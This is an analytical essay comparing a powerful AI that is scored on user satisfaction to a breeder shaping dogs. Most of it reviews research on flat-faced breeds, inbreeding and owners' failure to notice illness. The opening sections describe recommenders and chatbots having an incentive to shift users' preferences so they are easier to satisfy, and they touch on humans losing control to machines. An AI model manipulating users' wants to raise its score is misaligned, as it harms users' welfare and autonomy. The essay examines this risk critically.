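# Long-run risks of a powerful optimizer shaping the traits and preferences of those it serves

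## The concern and the terms it needs

A powerful AI system that people rely on, and that is scored on how well it satisfies them, could over time make them easier to satisfy. This risk is older than AI and can arise with any *caretaker*, meaning whoever controls others' living conditions and has some influence over which of their traits persist. Dog breeders are caretakers of dogs, schools are to some extent caretakers of children, and an AI system that ran much of a person's day would be one too. A caretaker that counts satisfaction as success can increase it by improving the service or by changing those it serves.

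Suppose a canteen earns a bonus based on the share of plates that come back clean. The cook can make better food. Heavy salting might also work, if after a few months it changes the diners' tastes so that they no longer enjoy anything milder. The cook might also drop the dishes that fussy eaters like, so that they go elsewhere. The share of clean plates then rises because the canteen feeds different people, although nobody's taste has changed. The bonus is the same in every case, so an *optimizer*, meaning a system that searches for whatever actions raise a given score, will settle on better cooking only where that is the easiest route.

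AI could change people through their preferences, by altering what adult users want; through education, by teaching children and so helping form the wants with which they begin adult life; and through reproduction, by influencing who finds a partner and who has children. Only the last of these can change human genes. More than 1.2 billion people use OpenAI's ChatGPT each week and more than 100 million pay for it, according to company figures from December 2026 in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Usage data in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) show people using it more often and for more kinds of tasks over time.

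### From Butler to Minsky

The comparison with domestic animals is older than computers. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off for it. Butler reasoned that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce, much as people depend on livestock. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine, so it is hard to know how much of this Butler meant. The argument from dependence is weak in any case. Butler's own list of kindly treated animals includes sheep, which people eat. Needing animals gives a keeper a reason to keep them alive and productive, but that alone is not a reason to treat them well.

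Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the idea its best-known form. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about an early robot, Brad Darrach (1970) asked what would happen if computers came to run a country's economy or its nuclear defences. Minsky answered that people might never get control back, and added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Darrach had already explained that control could be lost without malice, since a computer able to write its own programs could write one that overrode its ethical instructions. In the same article, Minsky predicted a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, which was far too early.

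Minsky's remark is about who holds power. Philosophers have since objected that even a kind owner's pet is unfree, but neither the remark nor the objection addresses how pets change over many generations. Wolves that people kept became dogs, and some dogs became pugs. Writers on AI took up this part of the comparison only later, and they have not all meant the same thing by it.

### Breeding, unplanned selection and culture

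*Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* distinguishes four ways in which scholars have applied the word "domestication" to humans. Darwin's treatment raises the question of whether anyone has practised artificial selection on people. Others have used the word for the evolutionary effects of living in stable, human-made surroundings, for selection against aggression, and for selection by political means. All four uses concern evolution, but much of what people fear from AI does not, so it helps to distinguish deliberate breeding, unplanned selection and cultural influence.

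A trait is *heritable* when genetic differences between individuals explain some of the variation in it, so offspring tend to resemble their parents in that trait. *Selection* is the process by which some traits become more common because people or circumstances keep, copy or breed the individuals that have them more than others. Selection changes the genes of the next generation if the trait is heritable, but otherwise it changes only who is present now, as in the canteen example.

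In deliberate breeding, the breeder chooses parents to produce a particular trait. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in 1959, selecting only for tameness towards people. Huxiu's *AI驯化人，是不是人驯化狗的下一集？* (2026) reports that in fewer than ten generations the foxes were wagging their tails, and that they also had floppy ears and white patches, which Belyaev had not selected for. Geneticists call such a change a *correlated response*, in which selection on one trait also changes another that shares genes with it.

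*Are we the Wolves now?*, an early 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, fully controls human reproduction. It breeds people for compliance, calm, narrow mental specialities or bodies that need less upkeep. The process might start with nudges towards certain couples and end with gene editing and artificial wombs. The post also raises the question of whether the resulting people could question their situation, or whether they would be "bred to accept it". That question is a good one even though the scenario is weak. The scenario requires an AI that has total control and also wants a particular kind of human, and the post gives no evidence for either. One reader replied that conditioning people psychologically would be far quicker than breeding them, and that present models already have plenty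 of opportunities to do it.

Selection can change a population without anyone aiming for the result. In Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*, Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, says that grey wolves began to hang around human camps some 30,000 years ago, and people chased away or killed the more reactive ones. Genes for skittishness and aggression became rarer, though nobody was trying to make a dog. Shelbyville Times-Gazette's *Why haven't farm animals evolved against humans?* uses tame foxes and tuskless elephants to contrast planned and unplanned selection. Ivory hunters never wanted elephants without tusks, but those were the ones they left alive. Popularity changes dog breeds in the same way, because each buyer picks one appealing puppy without intending the combined effect of all the purchases on the breed.

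In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?*, a 2024 paper in The Quarterly Review of Biology, Brooks considers how everyday use of AI could lead to unplanned selection in humans, leaving aside extinction and enslavement. Brooks starts from the principle that natural selection follows inevitably wherever genetic differences between individuals lead to differences in how much they reproduce. Those differences in reproduction arise from interactions with the physical environment, other species and other members of the same species. AI is now part of many of these interactions, since people use it to remember things, talk to it and meet one another through it. It could therefore affect human genes without having any goal that concerns them.

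Brooks uses the biology of relations between species to work out the direction of such effects. In a mutualism, each side supplies something the other needs. Computers do some of the work of memory, as writing did before them, and Brooks suggests that human brains, which have shrunk over recent millennia, might shrink further, with safer births as one benefit. But mutualists can turn into parasites. Brooks's example is social media, which began as a useful way to keep in touch and then took so much attention that many users lack time for sleep and company. If this came to affect who survives and has children, resistance to it might spread. Brooks also expects selection on attention spans, personality and susceptibility to mood disorders, along with effects on who finds a mate.

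Brooks, the biologist who has worked out the genetic version of the comparison in some detail, says repeatedly that all of this is speculative. According to the summary in Neuroscience News' *How AI Could Shape Human Evolution in Subtle Yet Profound Ways*, Brooks concludes that the genetic effects are likely to be small compared with the immediate effects on people's lives and the effects on culture.

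Cultural influence changes what people learn, expect and want without changing their genes. *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a 2026 Gresham College lecture by the computer scientist Matt Jones, is mostly about this kind of influence. Jones argues that wolves were domesticated by staying near the campfire, without force. In what Jones calls a "Dog AI Life", software orders the groceries, spots illness before symptoms appear, and keeps up a person's social life. People gradually stop providing for themselves, and their choices narrow. In a "Cat AI Life", help is available but people can refuse it or walk away. Jones's nearest real example is the sensors that let old people stay at home while a system watches for falls and for "healthy" behaviour. These sensors reassure families, but they also define what counts as normal.

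None of Jones's human examples requires genetic change. The process is therefore much faster than breeding, because a human generation takes 25 years or more and a habit can disappear within one. It is also easier to undo, at least while some people remember how things were done before.

### Scores that stand in for goals

A *proxy measure* is something easy to observe that stands in for a goal that is hard to observe, as test scores do for education. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) describes how, once the scores become the target, teachers may teach to the test, and the scores no longer reliably reflect education. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* quotes the usual short statement of the problem, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

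AI developers cannot avoid proxies. They train a system by adjusting its internal numbers over many rounds so that it does better on a *training objective*, a score they have defined. Nobody knows how to write "this person's life goes well" as a score, so developers use something they can count. A *recommender system*, the software that decides which videos, posts or products each user sees, is typically trained to increase clicks or viewing time. A *language model*, the kind of program that chatbots run on, learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. When developers train one on user feedback, they collect people's ratings of its answers, or their choices between two answers, and adjust the model towards the answers people preferred. This feedback is a proxy for whether the answers did people any good.

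Unlike most test scores, clicks and ratings depend on what the user wants, and the system can affect what the user wants. A *preference shift* is a change in what a person wants, not in what the person knows. Telling a listener about a new band adds to the listener's knowledge, but leaving the listener unable, after a year, to sit through anything longer than two minutes is a preference shift. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Micah Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that a recommender trained for results over a long period has a direct incentive to shift users' preferences "so they are easier to satisfy". This is an *influence incentive*, meaning that the training objective gives the system a higher score if it changes its users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) traces the difficulty to the assumption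 that people's preferences don't change, which underlies existing methods of making AI do what people want.

Some writers reverse the comparison and treat AI as the dog. In Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI*, the economist Tyler Cowen observed in 2023 that dogs have done very well by getting humans to love them. He expected chatbots to do the same, since people will recommend and pay for the ones that please them most. *The Selfish Machine* likewise treats AI as the domesticated party, with people selecting it for traits such as docility and obedience. This is compatible with the worry about people becoming pets. Selection by users favours chatbots that are good at pleasing them, and one way to please users is to alter what they like, so chatbots could change the people who are selecting them.

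### Preference and welfare

A person's preferences are what they want or would choose, and their *welfare* is how well their life goes for them. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in, but on nearly every view it includes health and freedom from suffering, and people can want things that are bad for them. Preferences are still usually a fair guide to welfare, because people know a good deal about their own lives. They become a worse guide once the caretaker has helped form them, because people's preferences can then be better satisfied while nothing else in their lives improves.

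A widely shared social media post, which Huxiu translated and answered in November 2026, shows how easily people confuse the two. The post said that, from a dog's point of view, superintelligence arrived some 20,000 years ago in the form of humans, and that things turned out well because there are now about a billion dogs, most of them are fairly happy, and hardly any have to work. The Huxiu essay replies that people shaped dogs as tools, often harshly, and that obedience came with physical decline.

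The post's evidence is weaker than it looks. The figure of a billion dogs measures how well dogs reproduce under human care, and by that measure broiler chickens are also a great success. The claim that most dogs are happy is about welfare and may be true, but it leaves out the dogs that breeding has made ill. People also selected dogs for contentment around humans. Still, the post has a point against the view that dogs prove domestication is bad on the whole. Wolves go hungry and die of injuries, and it is far from obvious that the average dog is worse off.

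### What the comparison claims

The comparison does not need domestication to be bad on the whole. Put as an explicit argument, it runs like this:

1. A caretaker controls how a population lives and influences which traits or preferences persist in it.
2. The caretaker acts so as to raise some measure of success.
3. Changing the population can raise that measure, and so can serving it better.
4. Some of the changes that raise the measure lower the population's welfare.
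5. When that happens, the caretaker gets no signal of it, or does not act on the signal.
6. Therefore the caretaker will tend to make some changes that lower welfare.

The argument requires only that an optimizer has influence over those in its care and that its measure of success differs from their welfare. It doesn't require malice or an AI that wants pets. A breeder who loves the dogs can still meet both conditions.

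Some premises are better supported than others. Premise 1 is plainly true of dog breeders but still largely a forecast for AI, since a chatbot with a billion users has great reach but does not control how they live. Researchers can test premises 3 and 4 for both AI and dogs. People and dogs differ most on premise 5. People can complain, compare experiences, change provider or vote for a new law, while a dog that struggles to breathe cannot tell anyone. These options are a real protection and may be enough, but they work only as long as people mind what is happening to them, and a preference shift can change whether they do.

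## How selecting for appearance damaged dogs

For thousands of years people kept dogs mainly for company and for work such as hunting, herding and guarding. In Victorian Britain they also began to breed dogs for shows. *A new future for dog breeding* (Proschowsky, Arendt and colleagues, 2025) dates the first documented dog show to 1859, in Newcastle upon Tyne. For each breed, enthusiasts wrote a *breed standard*, a description of the ideal body, and judges gave prizes to the dogs that came closest to it. Breeders who wanted prizes, or whose customers wanted dogs like the winners, now had a reason to choose parents by their looks.

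Some breeds ended up with *extreme conformation*, a body shape so far from the ancestral form that it commonly harms the animal. The best-studied example is the short muzzle and flat face of *brachycephalic* breeds such as the Pug, the Bulldog and the French Bulldog. Under the American Kennel Club's standard, a Bulldog's face should be "extremely short". More often, according to Proschowsky and colleagues, breeders and judges came to read the same wording differently. The standard for the German Shepherd describes a back that slopes "slightly downwards", and in many dogs the slope is now steep. Proschowsky and colleagues suggest that in a line of very similar dogs, the judge notices the most exaggerated one. That dog wins and has puppies, the average dog becomes more exaggerated, and a later winner has to be more exaggerated still. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why the change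 had no obvious stopping point.

### The arithmetic of selection

Geneticists predict the effect of choosing parents with the *breeder's equation*:

R = h² × S

Here S, the *selection differential*, is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's. The *heritability*, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic effects parents pass on. R, the *response*, is how far the average moves in one generation. If the chosen parents have muzzles 10 millimetres shorter than average and the heritability is 0.4, their puppies' muzzles will be about 4 millimetres shorter. The other 6 millimetres came from things the parents do not pass on, such as chance events during growth.

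Selection on one trait can also cause a correlated response in another. Its size is

CR = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂

where trait 1 is the one breeders choose and trait 2 is the one that changes along with it. The *selection intensity*, i, is the selection differential counted in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely a trait varies. The terms h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of trait 2. The *genetic correlation*, r, runs from −1 to +1. It is negative when the genes that raise one trait tend to lower the other.

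Suppose breeders select for a look with a heritability of 0.4 by breeding only from the 38% of dogs that show it most (a selection intensity of about 1). The look then gains about 0.4 standard deviations each generation. Suppose also that a health trait has a heritability of 0.25 and a genetic correlation of −0.4 with the look. Health then changes by 1 × √0.4 × √0.25 × (−0.4) each generation, a loss of about 0.13 standard deviations, which is too small for a breeder to notice in a litter. After ten generations, if none of these numbers changed, the look would have gained about 4 standard deviations and health would have lost about 1.3. The average dog would then be less healthy than about 90% of the starting population. If the least healthy 5% were ill at the start, and the trait still followed a bell curve of the same width, about 35% would now be ill.

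The correlation of −0.4 is only an illustration. Ilska, McDonnell and Ladlow (2026) point out in *Quantitative genetic analysis of respiratory function and related traits* that nobody had yet published an estimate of the genetic correlation between muzzle length and the breathing disorder of flat-faced dogs.

The numbers would not stay constant for ten generations either. Selection reduces genetic variation, because once nearly every dog carries a favoured gene variant, choosing between dogs no longer changes how common it is. This has already happened to several variants that shorten the face, which Ilska and colleagues describe as nearly fixed in the most extreme breeds. The genetic correlation also changes as the variants behind it become more or less common.

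The equation also works best for traits that depend on many genes of small effect. Face length fits that description only partly, because one gene, SMOC2, accounts for 36% of its variation. *'Teleonomes in Tatters'* (McGreevy, Mellor and colleagues, 2026) quotes Darwin's similar view, from 1868, that the head shape of the bulldog and the pug probably arose suddenly before selection increased and fixed it.

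Finally, very sick animals leave fewer offspring, which should slow the decline. Caretakers can weaken this effect, for instance when a vet performs a caesarean on a bitch that could not have given birth alone. The formula is therefore fairly reliable for the next generation or two but unreliable by the tenth, though it shows how losses too small to see can add up.

In some breeds, selecting for a coat pattern also spread a disorder. *Prioritization of Appearance over Health and Temperament* (Morel, Malineau and colleagues, 2024), written by employees of the pet-food company Royal Canin, gives the Dalmatian as an example. Breeders who selected for distinct black spots also spread a variant of the gene SLC2A9 that raises the level of uric acid in the urine, and with it the risk of urinary stones. Breeders of very white dogs have spread deafness, apparently in part through a gene that controls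 the development of pigment cells, which both the coat and the inner ear need.

### Harm from the shape itself

In flat-faced dogs, the trait that breeders chose causes illness directly. Breeders shortened the bones of the face, but the soft tissue inside did not shrink to match. Morel and colleagues list an overlong soft palate, oversized structures inside the nose, and narrow nostrils, all of which obstruct airflow. The resulting disorder is *brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome*, or BOAS. Affected dogs breathe noisily and with effort, and tire quickly. They also cope badly with heat, because dogs cool themselves by panting, which requires a clear airway. Some collapse from lack of oxygen, and a few die.

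Researchers had done little to measure how face shape affects the risk of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS) until *Impact of Facial Conformation on Canine Health* (Packer, Hendricks and colleagues, 2015) showed that the risk rises as the muzzle gets shorter relative to the skull. *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS* (Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has since extended this kind of work from the three best-known breeds to 898 dogs of 14 others. Muzzle length is much less useful for predicting which Pugs will be ill, because nearly all Pugs have very short muzzles and the remaining differences between them explain little. Body fat and nostril width also matter.

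The shortened skull causes other problems too. Shallow sockets leave the eyes bulging and exposed, so they dry out and ulcerate. Teeth grow crowded and twisted in the short jaw, and excess facial skin forms folds that become infected. Puppies with very large heads get stuck during birth. The tightly curled tail of the Pug and the Bulldog comes from malformed vertebrae, and dogs with severe tail malformations tend to have others further up the spine, where they can damage nerves. Good food and an attentive owner can reduce some of this suffering, but they can't change the dog's shape, which its puppies inherit.

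### Harm from closed breeding

Breeders have also harmed dogs by mating them within small, closed populations, which would happen even in a breed of ordinary-looking dogs. Many breeds began with few founders, and once a kennel club closed a breed's *stud book*, the register of its members and their parents, only the offspring of registered dogs could join. The British Kennel Club closed its overall register completely in 1971. Breeders narrowed the gene pool further by using prize-winning males to sire a great many litters and by mating relatives to preserve a winning type.

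Many harmful gene variants are *recessive*, meaning that a dog becomes ill only if it inherits a copy from each parent. In a large, mixed population, two carriers of the same rare variant seldom meet. Relatives are much more likely to share one. Geneticists measure this with the *inbreeding coefficient*, F, the chance that a dog's two copies of a gene both descend from the same copy in a shared ancestor. If a recessive variant makes up a fraction q of all copies in the population, the share of dogs with two copies is

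q² + F × q × (1 − q)

If a recessive disease allele has a frequency (q) of 2% and there is no inbreeding, one dog in 2,500 has the disease. If the inbreeding coefficient (F) is 0.25, as it is for puppies of a brother and sister, about one in 190 has it. A popular champion that carries one copy of the allele raises both q and F, because about half its puppies inherit the copy and its descendants are mating with one another within a few generations.

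*The effect of inbreeding, body size and morphology on health* (Bannasch, Famula and colleagues, 2021) estimated F from the DNA of 49,378 dogs. The average across 227 breeds was 0.249, almost exactly the figure for the offspring of a brother and sister, although it mostly reflects generations of shared ancestry rather than recent matings between siblings. Only 12 breeds were below 0.10. The paper then compared these figures with insurance records, mostly Swedish, of how often dogs needed veterinary care beyond routine visits. Breeds with F below 0.125 needed about as much care as mixed-breed dogs. Those between 0.125 and 0.25 needed 22% more, and those above 0.25 needed 29% more.

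These are averages for whole breeds, so other differences between breeds could account for part of the gap. Size matters more than inbreeding in the study's model, which predicts 37% more care for a 60-kilogram breed than for a 5-kilogram one, but only 10% more for a 30-kilogram breed with an inbreeding coefficient of 0.40 than for one of the same size with no inbreeding. Border Terriers and Basenjis are highly inbred but need little care, perhaps because their most harmful genetic variants have died out, while Pomeranians are less inbred but need a lot.

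Genetic evidence, however, supports the recessive-variant explanation. In *The Association between the Abundance of Homozygous Deleterious Variants and the Morbidity*, Subramanian and Kumar (2024) found that breeds needing more care had about twice as many harmful recessive variants present in two copies as breeds needing less.

The two kinds of harm need different remedies. If a breed had enough variation left, breeders could lengthen its muzzle without bringing in new dogs, but the recessive diseases would remain. Bringing in unrelated flat-faced dogs would reduce inbreeding but leave the airways blocked. In practice, the problems overlap. The 14 flat-faced breeds in Bannasch and colleagues' data needed about 21% more care than the others, but they were also more inbred, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the difference comes from the face.

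### What veterinary records show

The largest body of evidence on the health of ordinary pet dogs comes from VetCompass, a programme at the Royal Veterinary College in London that collects anonymised records from about 30% of British veterinary practices. *Dog breeds and conformations in the UK in 2019* (O'Neill, McMillan and colleagues, 2023) used these records to classify 2.24 million dogs by breed, and 17.6% of them belonged to flat-faced breeds. *Estimation of the size, density, and demographic distribution* estimates that the UK had 12.64 million pet dogs that year, and the same share of that population would be about 2.2 million. French Bulldogs made up 3.0% of the dogs classified and 7.0% of those under a year old, among which they were the most common single breed.

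To find out whether these dogs are less healthy, O'Neill, Pegram and colleagues took a random sample of 22,333 from the 955,554 dogs in the VetCompass records for 2016. They extracted every disorder that vets had recorded for each dog that year and published the results in *Unravelling the health status of brachycephalic dogs in the UK* (2020). On their own, the raw figures suggest that a flat face makes no difference, because flat-faced dogs and purebred dogs with medium-length faces both had 13% more disorders than crossbreeds, and long-faced dogs had 11% more.

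The raw figures are misleading because the flat-faced dogs were younger, with a median age of 3.3 years against 5.3 for medium-faced dogs, and so had had less time to fall ill. After adjustment for age, weight, sex, neutering and insurance, flat-faced dogs had 24% more disorders a year than crossbreeds. The excess for medium-faced dogs shrank to 4%, and long-faced dogs showed no clear difference. In the raw data, flat-faced dogs also had about a third of the odds of arthritis, but after adjustment the difference was no longer statistically significant.

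The team also compared flat-faced dogs with all other dogs on the 30 most common disorders. Flat-faced dogs were more likely to have eight of them and less likely to have two, claw injuries and undesirable behaviour. The other 20 showed no clear difference. The largest gap was in ulcers of the cornea, the clear front of the eye, which vets recorded in 2.4% of flat-faced dogs and 0.4% of the others during the year. Flat-faced dogs were also more likely to have heart murmurs, umbilical hernias and ear infections.

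This result is less dramatic than photographs of gasping Bulldogs suggest, partly because the sample included 34 flat-faced breeds. The most common was the Chihuahua, whose face is much less flat than a Pug's, so averages over the whole group understate the harm in the worst-affected breeds. The records also contain only what vets diagnosed, and owners often think noisy breathing is normal. Still, flat-faced dogs do not appear to be sicker in every respect, since the researchers found no clear difference between them and other dogs on two-thirds of the common disorders.

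### Why the lifespan figures disagree

Estimates of how long French Bulldogs live range from 4.5 years to about ten. *Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs* (Teng, Brodbelt and colleagues, 2022), which is also based on VetCompass data, gives a life expectancy at birth of 4.5 years for French Bulldogs, 11.2 for all dogs and 11.8 for crossbreeds. *Longevity of companion dog breeds* (McMillan, Bielby and colleagues, 2024) reports a median lifespan of 9.8 years for French Bulldogs and 12.0 for crossbreeds. *Health status and disease prevalences in French bulldogs in Germany* (Hinze, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of owners, reports a mean age at death of 8.3 years, from 75 deaths.

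The British estimates differ mainly because Teng and colleagues used only dogs that had died, including 232 French Bulldogs. That method works if a breed's numbers are steady, but Kennel Club registrations of French Bulldogs rose from 2,771 in 2011 to 39,266 in 2020. If the first dogs of a breed reached a country as puppies five years ago, any that have died there were under five. The average age at death is therefore under five, even if most of the dogs still alive will reach twelve. French Bulldogs were not far from this extreme. Their median age was 1.3 years in 2013, according to *Demography and disorders of the French Bulldog population under primary veterinary care*, and still only 2.0 in 2019. Teng and colleagues explain this problem and warn that their estimate leans towards early deaths.

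McMillan and colleagues had records of 584,734 dogs, about half of them still alive. They counted a dog alive at four as having survived for at least four years. For each age, they compared the number of deaths with the number of dogs still under observation, then multiplied the chances of surviving each successive period to find the age that half the dogs reach. Including many healthy two-year-olds therefore informs the estimate of survival through the first two years without lowering the estimate for later ones.

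Breed registries supplied 45% of the data, and a dog whose death nobody reported would count as alive and make its breed look longer-lived. The researchers also warn that a sudden rise in a breed's popularity could still bias the result downwards.

Another solution is to calculate lifespans only from dogs born long enough ago to have lived out their lives. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis*, a paper on cancer and lifespan in dogs, uses breed lifespans calculated this way, from dogs born between 1988 and 2002. Researchers cannot do this for the French Bulldogs of the recent boom until those dogs have grown old.

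The true lifespan of French Bulldogs is therefore probably much nearer to ten years than to four and a half. McGreevy and colleagues still repeated the lower figure in September 2026, and called it a median although it is a mean. Even by the higher estimate, French Bulldogs live about two years less than crossbreeds, and at any given age they die at about 2.2 times the rate, so the case against the breed's present shape does not depend on the lower figure. Flat-faced purebreds as a group have a median lifespan of 11.2 years, against 12.8 for medium-faced ones.

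### Crossing Pugs with longer-nosed dogs

If the genes that give Pugs a flat face also produced the traits owners love, breeders could not remove the harm without losing those traits. *A solution right under our nose* (Youens, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing 51 Pugs with 51 Jugs (Pug and Jack Russell Terrier crosses) and 48 Puggles (Pug and Beagle crosses). All were British pets. One vet examined every dog and graded its breathing before and after three minutes of exercise, from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe disease). Owners answered standard questionnaires about their dog's behaviour and their relationship with it.

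No Pug had a breathing grade of 0, while 98 of the 99 crosses did. Of the 51 Pugs, 24 had grade 2 or 3, which vets treat as clinical disease. The muzzle was on average 15% as long as the rest of the skull in Pugs, and more than twice that in the crosses. The crosses also had fewer eye, skin and joint problems. Owners rated quality of life as "excellent" for 59% of Pugs, 92% of Jugs and 81% of Puggles. The typical Pug owner reported spending about four times as much a month on vets as the typical owner of a cross.

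Pugs, Jugs and Puggles did not differ clearly in excitability, aggression, fear or anxiety when left alone, and owners felt about equally close to all three. Pugs were harder to train than either cross. Puggles were less attached to their owners than Pugs and Jugs were, and Puggle owners were the most likely to find their dog's behaviour worse than they had expected. The crosses therefore differed from Pugs in more than face shape, but they had not lost the qualities that owners say they value.

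The breathing result is too large for any ordinary flaw in the study to explain. The evidence on temperament is weaker, since it rests on owners' reports and a study of 150 dogs can miss modest differences. The examiner could also see which kind of dog they were examining. Crossing both lengthens the muzzle and reduces inbreeding, so the study cannot show how much each contributed to the dogs' general health.

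More than half of the crosses were also first-generation, with one parent from each breed. Such a dog rarely inherits the same harmful recessive variant from both parents. When first-generation crosses mate with each other, some puppies will again inherit two Pug copies of a gene, so muzzles and health will probably vary more. Crossing can also combine the breeds' faults. Both Pugs and Beagles tend to put on weight, and over a third of the Puggles were severely overweight.

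Breeders could instead keep the breed pure and select the dogs that breathe best. Ilska and colleagues, two of whom work for the Royal Kennel Club, analysed over 4,000 breathing tests and estimated the heritability of the test grade at 0.21 to 0.49, depending on the breed, which is high enough for selection to work. *Evaluation of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome breeding test results in Finland* reports that the offspring's grade was 0.24 to 0.39 points higher for each extra point in a parent's grade. Improvement at that rate would take several generations of consistent selection, whereas crossing achieved more in one. Breeders have tested fewer than 2% of the registered dogs in each of the three breeds that Ilska and colleagues studied.

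### Healthy dogs and farm birds

Most breeds are not in the Pug's condition. Of the 155 breeds that McMillan and colleagues compared with crossbreeds, 47% lived longer and 26% lived shorter lives. Purebreds had a median lifespan of 12.7 years, slightly more than crossbreeds, though the crossbreeds in the data included many dogs from rescue charities, which may have had harder lives. Border Terriers had a median lifespan of 14.2 years. Proschowsky and colleagues, who strongly criticize extreme shapes, also defend purebreds for their predictability, since an owner who knows how large a puppy will grow and how it is likely to behave can choose one that suits the household.

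Domestication also long predates the damage. It began at least 15,000 years ago and made dogs numerous, while closed registers and prizes for exaggerated bodies date from only the last 160 years or so. The harm came from this particular way of choosing which dogs to breed, rather than from domestication itself.

Selecting for traits other than appearance can also harm animals, as it has with farm birds. Breeders selected *broilers*, the chickens people raise for meat, for rapid growth. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta raised a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed, and reported in 2014 that at eight weeks the older strain weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the modern one 4.2. The birds' legs have not become strong enough to match this growth. In a 2008 study, Toby Knowles and colleagues scored the walking of 51,000 British broilers and found that at about 40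 days old, over a quarter walked poorly and 3% could hardly walk at all. Commercial turkeys have such broad breasts that they have difficulty mating naturally, so farms rely on artificial insemination.

William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, showed that a different target could reverse such harm. Breeders of laying hens usually chose the individuals that laid the most eggs. In a shared cage this can favour bullies, because a hen may lay well by pecking its cage-mates and keeping them from the food. Muir housed each family of hens together, left their beaks untrimmed, and kept or rejected whole families according to how well the group did. In results published in 1996, the share of hens that died within a year fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the third, about the same as among unselected hens housed alone. Differences between the years may have contributed to such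 a steep fall.

Egg production also rose, from 91 eggs per hen to 237, largely because more hens survived. Muir was still breeding for production, but a family in which hens killed one another now scored badly, so selection disfavored pecking. A hen's pain or boredom would have affected the choice of parents only if it also reduced egg production or survival.

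## Why owners and breeders missed the harm, and what revealed it

Unlike egg producers, who have little reason to measure a hen's boredom, most people who buy a Pug want it to be happy. Even so, owners of flat-faced dogs mostly failed to notice the harm to their pets.

In *Do dog owners perceive the clinical signs related to conformational inherited disorders* (2012), Rowena Packer and colleagues questioned the owners of 285 dogs of 68 breeds. The dogs were non-emergency patients at a veterinary referral hospital. Owners described how often their dog struggled for breath, and what noises it made, in four situations, and the researchers turned the answers into a score out of 40. Owners then said whether the dog had ever had "breathing problems". Thirty-one dogs met the criteria for BOAS. Their median score was 20, but 58% of their owners reported no breathing problem.

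With a group of only 31, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from about 40% to 75%. But the scores came from the owners' own answers, so these people had noticed the noise and the effort and did not count them as a problem.

Packer, O'Neill and colleagues (2019) found the same gap in a much larger online survey of 2,168 owners of Pugs, French Bulldogs and Bulldogs, reported in *Great expectations, inconvenient truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship*. On the same 40-point score, 39.1% of the dogs scored 8 or higher, which suggests a clinically relevant obstruction, but only 17.9% of owners said their dog had a breathing problem. More than half of the dogs that scored 8 or higher must therefore have had owners who reported no breathing problem.

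Most owners (70.9%) rated their dog's general health as very good or the best possible, although one dog in five had already had surgery for a problem linked to its shape. Most (63.1%) also thought their dog was healthier than average for its breed, while 6.8% thought it was less healthy.

Some of this optimism was probably justified, because the median age was just over two and many of the dogs had not yet had time to fall ill. Most dogs can also be healthier than the mean if a few very sick ones pull it down. But as many dogs are less healthy than the typical dog as are healthier, and a few very sick dogs can't easily explain a ratio of nine to one. Owners of healthy dogs may have been more willing to answer, though Packer and colleagues suspected the reverse, since some diseases were more common in their survey than in vets' records.

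The owners were attached to their dogs, with emotional closeness averaging about 4.3 out of 5 on a standard questionnaire. Earlier research had found that strongly attached owners visit the vet more often and follow advice more readily, regardless of cost. Attachment therefore helps a dog once its owner believes it is ill, but many owners in these surveys never came to believe that.

### Why the signs looked normal

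Owners often explain noisy breathing as "normal for the breed", and they are right about the breed. In the crossbreeding study, not one Pug had entirely normal breathing. The owners' mistake is their choice of *baseline*, the state against which they measure a change or difference. Comparing a Pug with other Pugs can identify a dog that is worse than the rest, but it cannot reveal a fault they all share or a decline across the breed. If every Pug's breathing became a little worse over twenty years, each dog would still look about average.

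A dog may sleep sitting up, or with a toy in its mouth, because this keeps its airway open, and Packer and colleagues suggest that owners mistake such habits for cute quirks. Only 2.7% of owners in the survey reported a sleeping problem, compared with half of the owners in an earlier study of 100 Pugs and French Bulldogs awaiting airway surgery. Those 100 dogs were sicker, which must account for part of the difference. In the survey, dogs whose owners did report a problem had worse scores, so owners seem not to call something a problem until it reaches a certain severity, when it may be harder to treat.

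Breed standards gave breeders a further reason to see the harmful shape as correct. *Beauty versus the beast* (Youens, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) points out that the UK Kennel Club's standards ask for a "short and broad" muzzle in the Bulldog and a "tightly curled" tail in the Pug. Every standard also carries a general warning against exaggerations that damage health, but a judge can see the curl of a tail in seconds and would need an X-ray to see the malformed vertebrae behind it. The public has learned to recognise breeds by the same features. When Youens and colleagues showed people three pictures of Bulldogs, 70% thought the most exaggerated dog was purebred, but only 29% thought the least exaggerated one was.

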